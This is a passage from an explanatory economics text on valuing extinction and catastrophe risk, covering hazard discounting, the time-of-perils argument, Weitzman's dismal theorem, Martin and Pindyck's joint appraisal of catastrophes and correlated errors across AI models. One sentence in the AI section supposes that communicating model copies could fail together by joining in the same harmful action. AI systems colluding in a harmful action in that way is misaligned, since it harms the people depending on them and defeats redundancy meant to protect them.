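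This explanation of behaviour is hard to reconcile with the size of the discount rates people already use. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of 33% a year, and they put the usual rate in economic models at around 5%. Doubling a hazard of 0.1% would barely change either rate. Growiec and Prettner also observe that governments act as if M were almost zero. Someone who believes M is almost zero has no reason to pay for prevention, so people have to acknowledge the risk before they have any motive to reduce it.

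Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for interventions that people believe will lower the hazard, which includes every project meant to prevent extinction.

### Projects that change the hazard

Hazard discounting fits projects that do not affect whether humanity survives, such as a railway. If a railway yields a benefit b every year until extinction, and there is no other reason to discount, it is worth b/M. Doubling the hazard M halves that value.

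Now suppose a project removes the hazard for one year only. Without it, expected welfare is u/M. With it, people enjoy this year's utility and are then certain to start the next year with the same prospects as before, so welfare is u + u/M. The gain is exactly u, whatever M is. A higher hazard makes extinction this year more likely, but it also shortens the future that extinction would destroy, and the two effects cancel:

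M × u/M = u

A project that permanently halves the hazard raises welfare from u/M to 2u/M, a gain of u/M. The next table compares the possibilities using centuries instead of years, so u is now the utility of a century.

| Hazard per century | Expected welfare | Gain from removing this century's hazard | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from halving it for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
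| 20% | 5u | u | 0.005u | 5u |
| 2% | 50u | u | 0.05u | 50u |
| 0.2% | 500u | u | 0.5u | 500u |

Part of the paradox remains in the last two columns. A project that removes one danger adding 0.1 points to the hazard is worth a hundred times less in a world that is otherwise very dangerous, because something else will probably end humanity soon. If the project instead removes a given share of this century's hazard, its value doesn't depend on the overall level. Delay also brings back some of the paradox, because research that takes thirty years to work is useful only if humanity lasts that long. The probability of that is 97% at a hazard of 0.1% a year and 74% at 1%.

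A planner who discounts for any other reason reaches a different answer. If pure time preference is δ, on top of the hazard, then removing one year's hazard gains

u × M / (M + δ)

This gain rises with M. With Freeman and Groom's δ of 0.5%, it is 0.17u at a hazard of 0.1% and 0.67u at 1%. For a selfish person, the risk of her own death, m, replaces δ. With m again at 1.25%, she would gain 0.07u from removing a hazard of 0.1% and 0.44u from removing one of 1%. Her discount rate rises when she learns that extinction is more likely, as Growiec and Prettner say, but so does the amount she should be willing to pay to prevent it this year.

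The reason for discounting can matter even when the rate does not change. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, compare two planners who face a possible collapse of civilisation. The standard planner adds up utility over time and discounts it at δ + M, where δ is pure time preference and M is the hazard rate of collapse. The other has no pure time preference but is averse to risk over humanity's total utility, and so particularly dislikes an early collapse. If consumption and the hazard are constant, this planner discounts at M + εu, where ε measures the risk aversion and u is utility per period. When εu equals δ, the two planners discount at the same rate and would make the same choices about ordinary investments such as railways.

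The two planners disagree once policy can change the hazard. Relative to extra consumption today, a small cut in this year's hazard is worth u/(M + δ) per unit of hazard to the standard planner and u/M to the risk-averse one. If M is 0.1% and δ is 0.5%, the risk-averse planner values the cut six times as much. That planner cares less about extra consumption now because humanity can already expect to accumulate a large total if it survives. In a climate model, Bommier and colleagues found that switching from the standard planner to the risk-averse one changed policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100. They do not claim that either planner is right. Both fit the same interest rates, so market data are not enough to determine how much to spend on survival.

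### Danger that lasts for a short time

People who study existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, often believe both that this risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses similar arithmetic to argue that the first belief undermines the second.

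He takes a risk of 20% per century, or about 0.22% a year, as a pessimistic figure. In his basic model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century's value. Lowering only this century's risk can never gain more than one century's value. Cutting the risk in every century by 10% would gain five-ninths of a century's value, and even a 90% cut in every century would gain only 45 centuries' value.

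Reducing extinction risk is worth more if future centuries are better than the present one, but the increase is largest for people who think the risk is low. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

All of these cases assume that the hazard stays at the same level. Suppose instead that it is 10% in this period and 0.1% in every later one. Those who survive the first period can expect 1,000u, so removing the first risk gains

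0.1 × 1,000u = 100u

If the first risk were 20%, the gain would be 200u. Here, a higher estimate of present risk strengthens the case for prevention, as long as later risk is expected to be low. Thorstad calls the view that risk is high now but will be low later the "time of perils" hypothesis, and considers it the best way to reconcile high risk with astronomical value.

The value of reducing this century's risk depends on how long the perilous period lasts, because the reduction doesn't lower the risk in later centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period. For two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, his text gives a value of 160 centuries, but his table and formula give 16.

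| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the gain from prevention is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N − 1), where r is the risk in each of N perilous centuries. This expression is largest when r is 1/N, so raising the estimate of the risk increases the value of prevention until the estimate reaches 1/N, then reduces it. The peak is at 50% with two perilous centuries and 10% with ten.

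Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Pessimists blame powerful new technology for the present risk, and future technology will be even more powerful. He discusses a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas most pessimists worry about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create dangers, because technology that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, although each country would rather let others pay for safety.

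*Extinction risk and longtermism*, which is a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. On that view the time of perils does not have to be likely to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a risk of 20% this century will fall to 0.1% afterwards, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%. Removing this century's risk then gains

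0.9 × u + 0.1 × 200u = 20.9u

This is a strong objection to relying on the constant-risk model alone. But 20u of the gain comes from the less likely case, so the result is only as reliable as the 10% estimate.

The disagreement is more open for AI than Thorstad's conclusion might suggest. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for instance by giving one actor the means to manage every other risk. If the risk is mainly in the first years of building such systems and low afterwards, safety work in those years resembles the 100u example. If every new generation of AI brings a similar risk, safety work resembles the constant-hazard case, and the gain from making one generation safe is much smaller.

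### When people die together

Cost-benefit analysis usually values safety using the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Analysts multiply this figure by the expected number of deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) discuss an example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein which shows that this method ignores how many people could die at once. One hazard is certain to kill 200 people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each has 200 expected deaths, so at $8 million per life, eliminating any one of them is worth $1.6 billion.

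For extinction, the method leaves out the loss of future generations as well as the grouping of deaths. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from some new cause this year. If the risks are independent, about 8 million people die, and births can replace them. If the risks are perfectly correlated, the expected number of deaths is still 8 million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that no later generation will exist. With a hazard of 0.1% a year from other causes, humanity's expected future is 1,000 years, so the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000u, or one year of the whole world's utility. A planner who does not mind whether people die together or separately would still count this loss.

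A separate question, which also arises for disasters with survivors, is whether joint deaths are worse in themselves. Rheinberger and Treich define a risk as more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but spreads the possible totals more widely. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk. The American president and vice-president act on this preference when they take separate planes. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family should travel together if they must fly and know that one of four planes is defective but not which one. Each member's chance of survival is the same either way, and flying together nearly eliminates the chance that some will be left to mourn the others.

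In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for sharing risk fairly. For example, a manager might have to choose between giving one of two workers a 20% risk of death and giving each of them a 10% risk.

| Arrangement | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker bears the whole risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Equal risks, independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
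| Equal risks, same cause | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in every row. A manager who judges only by the number of deaths, and prefers equal independent risks to putting all the risk on one worker, must consider two deaths less than twice as bad as one. A manager averse to catastrophes considers them more than twice as bad, and so must prefer the unfair arrangement.

Keeney assumed that risks are independent, which they rarely are in a real catastrophe. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends his result to correlated risks and derives conditions under which greater equity and greater correlation make a situation more catastrophic. In the workers' case, if two deaths are 2.5 times as bad as one, sharing the risk equally adds 2.5% to the expected harm when the risks are independent and 25% when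 they have the same cause.

Later welfare theory has produced respectable arguments on both sides. Suppose two people each have a utility of 1 if they live and 0 if they die. A coin toss could decide whether both live or both die, or it could decide which one lives. Expected total utility is 1 in both cases. Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that a planner should find, for each outcome, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average those levels over the outcomes. If the planner dislikes inequality, one survivor and one death might be as good as a utility of 0.25 each. The shared fate averages 0.5, so the planner would prefer it.

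Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a rule that can reverse this ranking. Under the rule, the shared fate has a value of 1 − 0.5ε and the certain single death a value of 1, so a positive ε means catastrophe aversion. The risk-averse planner spent more on survival because of the same kind of aversion, applied to humanity's total utility over time. This aversion lets a planner discount the future without giving any generation less weight because of when it is born.

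Rheinberger and Treich point out two drawbacks of these rules. A planner who uses them may reject a policy that everyone affected would prefer before knowing the outcome, and the planner's judgment of a policy can depend on the welfare of people it does not affect. They also find that a catastrophe-averse planner spends more on reducing a risk than a neutral planner does, but does not necessarily spend more when the risk becomes more catastrophic.

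Public opinion gives catastrophe aversion little support. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for everyone in the group. The catastrophe-averse answer is the certain death, and 100 people chose it. However, when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the gamble, and most of the later surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review also found little catastrophe aversion. In one, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

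The answers depend heavily on wording. In an experiment on a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose to gamble when the researchers described the options by how many would die, and 72% chose the safe option when they described them by how many would be saved. Most of the surveys also concern fewer than a thousand deaths, which would leave hospitals, governments and families elsewhere intact. Sunstein argues that 200 million deaths deserve extra weight because losing two-thirds of the American population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. An official can accept that argument by including institutional collapse and survivors' suffering in the estimate of the damage, without holding that deaths are worse merely because they happen together.

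## Catastrophes too large for a discount rate, 2009–2015

A discount rate gives the present value of one more unit of future consumption, taking the overall level of future consumption as given. Economists call a project marginal if it is too small to change that level. A project that rescues an economy from collapse is non-marginal. As it takes effect, people become richer and each further unit of consumption matters less to them, so the discount rate that officials started with no longer applies.

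Suppose consumption per person is 100 this year and certain to be 50 next year, with a μ of 2 and no pure time preference. An extra unit next year is then worth four units today. Valuing a project that restores all 50 missing units at that rate gives 200, twice as much as people have, which is too high because each restored unit is worth less than the one before. The last one, which brings consumption back to 100, is worth only one unit today, and allowing for this decline cuts the total to 100. Each further unit that people give up this year also hurts more than the one before, so the most they would sacrifice for the project is 50. Officials can find this figure only by comparing total welfare with and without the project.

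A catastrophe can also make even the smallest project hard to value if nobody knows how bad the catastrophe could be. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption may then have no upper limit.

### The dismal theorem

The value of a guaranteed unit depends on average marginal utility across all possible futures. In the following example, each tenfold deeper fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the last, and μ is 2.

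| Consumption left | Probability | Marginal utility (normal = 1) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | 100 million | 100 |

Normal times add about 1 to the average. Each row adds ten times as much as the one above it, so the average is infinite if the pattern continues. The average is finite only if each tenfold deeper fall is more than a hundred times less likely than the one before.

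Weitzman argues that ignorance alone can produce a pattern like this. In ordinary rare-disaster pricing, economists assume they know the odds. If growth follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, a guaranteed unit is worth e^(−δ − μg + ½μ²σ²), which is always finite. Weitzman instead supposes that people must estimate σ from experience.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption is net of all damage from climate change and can fall arbitrarily close to zero. People have n observations to learn from. Their prior belief favours no particular scale, so the probability they give to σ declines in proportion to 1/σ^k, where a higher k represents stronger prior knowledge. After the n observations, the probability of a very large σ declines roughly as 1/σ^(n+k).

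The value of a guaranteed unit is now an average over every possible σ, and it contains the product

e^(½μ²σ²) × 1/σ^(n+k)

With a μ of 2 and an n + k of 10, this product is 7.4 when σ is 1, 2.9 when σ is 2, about 1,100 when σ is 3 and about 75 million when σ is 4. More observations raise the power, so the product starts growing at a higher σ. But an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite for every finite amount of data. Weitzman credits John Geweke with the first example of this kind, in 2001. Weitzman's own theorem covers many distributions besides the bell curve, and any utility function in which relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption falls.

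Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. He concluded that the outcome of a cost-benefit analysis may depend on events so extreme that nobody has observed them, and that this can matter more than the dispute over pure time preference. The infinity in the theorem appears at any rate of pure time preference. Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on climate policy.

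Weitzman combined 22 scientific studies with an allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils to estimate a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude. Economists also had to guess how much damage such temperatures would do. Two damage formulas can agree that 2.5°C of warming reduces consumption by 2%, so experience of mild warming cannot show which is right. At 20°C, however, the formula that most climate models used leaves 43% of consumption, and the one Weitzman preferred leaves 27%. With a μ of 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth 5 times as much as normal under the first formula and 13 times under the second.

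### A floor under consumption

Weitzman got a finite answer by setting a consumption floor D, below which people die, and tying it to the value of a statistical life. Let v be that value as a multiple of a year's consumption. Someone who would give up 1% of a year's consumption to cut their risk of death by one in 10,000 has a v of 100.

If normal consumption is 1, μ is 2 and death has a utility of zero, the utility of consuming C is 1/D − 1/C. Normal life is therefore worth 1/D − 1. Since marginal utility at normal consumption is 1, this is also the rate at which a person trades consumption against a small risk of death:

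v = 1/D − 1, so D = 1 / (1 + v)

Weitzman took 100 as a rough value of v for an individual, which puts the floor at about 1% of normal consumption. He thought v was presumably much higher for a whole civilisation. In his example, if v is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. This share is qv / (1 + qv), where q is the probability of the catastrophe. The table applies the formula to other values of v.

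| v | Floor (share of normal consumption) | Worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

With the floor, the answer is finite but depends on v, a number nobody can measure. For the worst imaginable climate catastrophe, Weitzman thought v could be known to within about a factor of ten at best. In the table, a tenfold difference in v can mean giving up five-sixths of consumption instead of a third. He still preferred this floor to the alternatives because it connects the answer to a quantity that economists have studied. Charles Jones, who had used a nearly identical utility function to study health spending, later applied the value of a statistical life to AI.

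A computer simulation that draws 10,000 random futures from the first table has a 99% chance of missing the one-in-a-million row, even though that row contributes more than normal times and all the other rows combined. Weitzman therefore wanted analysts to sample the worst outcomes deliberately, down to losses of 99% or more, and to do more research on how likely those outcomes are and how to limit them quickly.

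### Replies to the theorem

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the climate economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that these conditions concern both the structure of uncertainty and risk aversion, and accepted that cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied where they hold.

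One condition is a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome declines slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. If each tenfold deeper fall in the first table were a thousand times less likely than the last, each row would contribute less than the one before, and officials could safely ignore the deepest falls. Weitzman argues that an analyst who assumes such a thin tail claims to know how quickly the odds decline for unprecedented events.

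Robert Pindyck argued that marginal utility, the other half of the calculation, should have an upper limit. With a limit of one million, the rows of the first table add up to about 12, no matter how many more rows follow. With a limit of 100 million, they add up to about 122. Pindyck's limit makes the total finite, but in this example raising the limit a hundredfold makes the total about ten times larger.

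Once there is a limit, a fat tail is not necessarily worse than a thin one. A thin tail with a 1% chance of losing 90% of consumption, and no chance of losing more, contributes 1 to average marginal utility. If every outcome in the first table were a hundred times less likely, the whole fat tail would contribute only about 0.12 under the lower limit. Officials worried about catastrophe should therefore not neglect severe but bounded losses just because their tails are thin.

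Antony Millner considered bounded utility in 2013 and discussed ways of measuring welfare that count deaths as well as lost consumption. Weitzman had already answered his critics in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and in a symposium to which Nordhaus and Pindyck also contributed. In the symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars. The basic ideas seem the right thing to defend. The critics showed that the infinity depends on assumptions that one may reasonably reject, but any replacement must include a judgement about how bad the worst case is, and for large enough risks that judgement can still decide the result.

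### Several catastrophes at once

Suppose two independent dangers like the one in Weitzman's example each have a 0.5% chance of ending all life and a v of 1,000. Removing either one is worth 83% of consumption. Removing both is worth 91%, less than the sum of 167%, because people cannot give up more than they have and each further sacrifice hurts more. Someone appraising the two dangers separately could approve two programmes that each cost 70% of consumption.

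Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, studied how a government should choose which catastrophes to avert. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. They credit economists of the early 1970s with showing that the values of large projects depend on one another, but believe their own paper was the first to ask which of several large projects to choose.

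In their simplest example, μ is 2 and two catastrophes, each of which would halve consumption, are certain to happen at a future date. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up 33% of consumption to avert it. If the second also threatened, they would give up 40% to avert the first, because they expect to be poorer and so value consumption more. To avert both they would give up 60%, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the two separate figures were added.

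Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would give up 40% to avert either catastrophe alone. But welfare is −5 if the government averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert exactly one. People who have given up 40% to remove the first catastrophe would give up another 20 points to remove the second. That is a third of their remaining 60%, which is less than the 35% it costs.

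### Benefits add and costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes of different kinds strike at random, independently and repeatedly. Each one permanently lowers consumption by some percentage, from which growth then continues. Let w be the willingness to pay to avert one kind of catastrophe, and c the share of consumption that averting it costs for ever. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

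G = (1 − w)^(1−μ) − 1 and K = (1 − c)^(1−μ) − 1

With a μ of 2, giving up half of consumption corresponds to a G or K of 1. The government should then choose the set of catastrophes that makes this ratio as large as possible:

(1 + G₁ + G₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) …]

The benefits add up because each project removes its own separate source of expected loss. The costs multiply because each new tax takes a share of what the earlier ones have left. If the government is already averting one catastrophe, a second is worth averting only if

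G₂ / K₂ > 1 + G₁

An isolated cost-benefit test would only require this ratio to exceed 1. The threshold for the second project rises with the value of the first.

Choosing projects in order, starting with the best, does not solve the problem. Martin and Pindyck give an example with one large catastrophe and two smaller ones, again with a μ of 2. People would give up 50% of consumption to avert the large one, and averting it costs 33%. They would give up 37.5% to avert each smaller one, and averting each costs 20%.

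| Catastrophes averted | Value of the ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 1.41 |

An official who picks the best single project first will start by averting the large catastrophe, then add one of the two smaller ones and stop, because adding the other would lower the ratio. The best choice is to avert both smaller catastrophes and accept the large one. To be sure of finding it, the official has to compare combinations, and seven catastrophes have 128 of them.

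Some shortcuts do work. A government should never avert a catastrophe whose cost exceeds the willingness to pay to avert it. If μ is exactly 1, separate cost-benefit tests give the right answer. When μ is high enough, the best policy is to avert only one catastrophe.

Small projects interact too if there are many of them. Suppose a government faces a long list of identical dangers, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. It should avert 17 of them if μ is 2, but only six if μ is 4. Averting these small dangers also raises the hurdle for averting a large one.

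### Seven catastrophes with rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven catastrophes, using published estimates where they could find them and guesses elsewhere. They set both growth and pure time preference at 2% a year. The last two columns show the willingness to pay to avert each catastrophe while the others remain, and whether the government should avert it.

| Catastrophe | Expected events per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
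|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, do not | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, do not |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, do not |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, do not | 2.0%, do not |

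Each of the seven catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test on its own at both values of μ, but the government should avert only five of them when μ is 2 and four when μ is 4. When μ is 4, the values of averting each one alone add up to 91% of consumption, while averting all seven together is worth 44%.

Stronger risk aversion favours action against the climate catastrophe, which is rare but severe. It also leads the government to drop the project to avert bioterrorism, even though people would pay more for it. When risk aversion (μ) is 2, the project's benefit-cost ratio is 1.6, above the hurdle of 1.4 that results from the other chosen projects. When μ is 4, the ratio rises to 2.9, but the hurdle rises to 4.8.

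The numbers are far too uncertain to serve as a list of priorities. For the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck roughly averaged estimates of 7% and 0.5%. They found no estimate of the cost of containing a pandemic, so they assumed 2% of consumption. They also treated the yearly risk of a climate catastrophe as constant, though they considered it more likely to rise. The case for appraising catastrophes together does not depend on any of these figures.

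Martin and Pindyck avoid Weitzman's infinity by assuming that catastrophes are not too fat-tailed, because welfare would otherwise be undefined. With a μ of 2, each tenfold deeper fall must be more than ten times less likely than the last. Their climate catastrophe easily meets this condition, since a tenfold deeper fall is 10,000 times less likely, but Weitzman argued that nobody knows how quickly the probability declines.

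### Catastrophes that kill

A pandemic kills people as well as reducing their incomes, so Martin and Pindyck had to express deaths as lost consumption.

*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that a fall in consumption takes away the units that people value least, whereas death takes away everything. People would therefore pay much more to avoid a 5% chance of dying than a 5% fall in consumption.

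Martin and Pindyck put the value of a statistical life at six times lifetime consumption, within the usual range of three to ten, so the death of a given share of the population is at least as bad as everyone's consumption falling by five times that share. A pandemic that kills 3.5% of people counts as a 17.5% fall in consumption. For nuclear terrorism, they assume a million American deaths, or 0.3% of the population, which counts as a 1.5% fall, and economic disruption adds another 4%.

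Martin and Pindyck (2021), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, later estimated that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. In the paper's 2019 version, they also found that the risk of a pandemic and the risk of economic collapse each raise the amount people would pay to avoid the other.

The five-to-one conversion does not work for the largest disasters. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed a fifth of the population would count as the loss of all consumption, so the model could not represent anything worse. The model does not fit extinction, because it assumes that catastrophes can recur and that survivors' consumption keeps growing. It also leaves out the generations who would never be born.

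### Appraising AI alongside other dangers

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of dangers whose worst cases might rival that of climate change. He felt that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but called this little more than intuition. He compared only genetically modified crops and asteroids with climate change in detail. He worried less about crops because natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations, and less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck. Neither kind of evidence exists for advanced AI, so by his test it looks more like climate change than like asteroids. This is a reason to examine AI's worst cases, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

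An appraisal of action against an AI catastrophe should therefore state the worst outcome it includes, the probability of that outcome and the value of a statistical life used to set any floor, and show how the result changes with each. If a programme is worthwhile at a v of both 100 and 1,000, officials do not need to choose between the two values. If it is worthwhile only at 1,000, they should state that approving it depends on a judgement about the value of civilisation.

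Officials should then appraise the programme together with whatever the government plans to do about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck's list includes neither AI nor nuclear war, but their figures show how much the hurdle could rise. Suppose μ is 2, the government averts the five catastrophes in the table and an AI programme would cost a further 2% of consumption for ever. On its own, the programme would pass if its benefit were worth more than 2% of consumption, but alongside the other five it would need to be worth about 2.9%. A research programme that costs a tiny fraction of consumption adds almost nothing to the hurdle itself, but it must still clear the hurdle that the larger projects create.

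The programmes may also overlap. If AI makes pathogens easier to design, the pandemic appraisal and the AI appraisal could both count the same deaths. Martin and Pindyck avoid this by grouping dangers by the policy that would avert them, so a single appraisal would count the benefits of faster vaccine production against natural, deliberate and AI-designed outbreaks.

Few policies would remove a danger completely, so the model also covers partial reductions in risk. With a μ of 2, people who would give up 50% of consumption to eliminate a catastrophe would give up 33% to halve its probability. Scaling the benefit in proportion to the reduction in probability would give only 25%, which undervalues partial protection.

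## Whether AI projects earn a positive or a negative premium, 2018–2026

AI failures are unlikely to be separate accidents, because so many users depend on the same few systems. If they were small and separate, a government could pool them like unrelated faults in an electricity grid and ignore the risk. But a shared failure can be large enough to reduce a whole country's consumption, and an AI boom could raise it. An official therefore has to ask whether a project's benefits would come after such a failure or during a boom.

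### Why many copies fail together

A developer can run many copies of a trained AI model at once, so a bank in London, a hospital in Madrid and a port in Singapore may all use the same model. They would then share its flaws, an attack that works on one copy would probably work on the others, and a faulty update could reach all three on the same day.

Suppose n firms each face an uncertain loss with variance σ², and any two losses have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average loss is

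σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρσ²

As the number of firms grows, this approaches ρσ² and not zero.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 firms in the dam example's country of 50 million taxpayers. Each firm's loss from AI failures is typically £1 million above or below what it expects. The premium is calculated assuming that taxpayers share the total equally and that the losses are unrelated to their other income.

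| Correlation between any two firms' losses | Typical gain or loss on the total | Total risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.1 billion | £8,000 |
| 0.01 | £1.0 billion | £0.8 million |
| 0.4 | £6.3 billion | £32 million |
| 0.7 | £8.4 billion | £56 million |

A correlation of 0.01, too small for any one firm to notice, raises the premium a hundredfold. The premiums are all still tiny for a country that consumes £1.25 trillion a year. But the premium rises with the square of the losses, so correlation matters more as losses grow. If each firm's typical loss were £10 million, the premium in the last row would be £5.6 billion.

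### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence comes from tests of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger group of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

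Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation directly. They asked small models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. They convert these figures into an effective number of independent forecasters:

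n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Adding more models barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.5 for copies and 2.5 for different models. Begin and colleagues also found that training a model to prefer answers that people like, a common step, raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 in the largest model they tested.

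Larger commercial models gave a similar result on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure probably overstates how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was the best possible forecast.

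Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a more general version of this objection. Two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlations in two large datasets shrank, and some became slightly negative. But they had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models.

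This dispute matters more for the choice of remedy than for the size of a loss. If every system fails against the same new attack, the losses arrive together whether the cause is similar training or an unusually difficult attack. Buying a variety of models helps only if similar training is the cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers some evidence that variety helps. Among 38 models, the pairs whose writing differed most in structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, though their agreement was still above chance.

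Test results are only a rough guide to financial losses because they show what happens when many models face the same question at once, as in a coordinated attack. Thousands of copies that each process a different invoice face different questions, so more of their errors should cancel out. Copies that can communicate could still fail together by joining in the same harmful action.

Shared failures also weaken insurance. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of disabling a main system and a 5% chance of disabling its backup. If the two failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the backup fails when the main system does is

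0.05 + 0.95ρ

The backup fails 43% of the time when people need it if the correlation is 0.40, and 70% of the time if it is 0.68. The backup power network in the earlier example had to be at least 73% reliable in the disaster to justify its cost, so it would not justify its cost at either correlation. It would do so only if the correlation were below about 0.23.

### The sign depends on when a project pays

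The pricing formula weights each payment by marginal utility at the time it arrives. A simple example with three possible futures shows how this works for AI. Consumption per person is 1 in an ordinary future, 2 after an AI boom and 0.6 after a disaster that people survive. With a μ of 2, marginal utility is 1 in the ordinary future, 0.25 in the boom and 2.78 in the disaster. Its average is

0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 2.78 = 0.943

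The table shows what a payment of 100 is worth if it arrives only in the future named.

| When the project pays 100 | Probability | Expected payment | Certainty equivalent | Value per unit of expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
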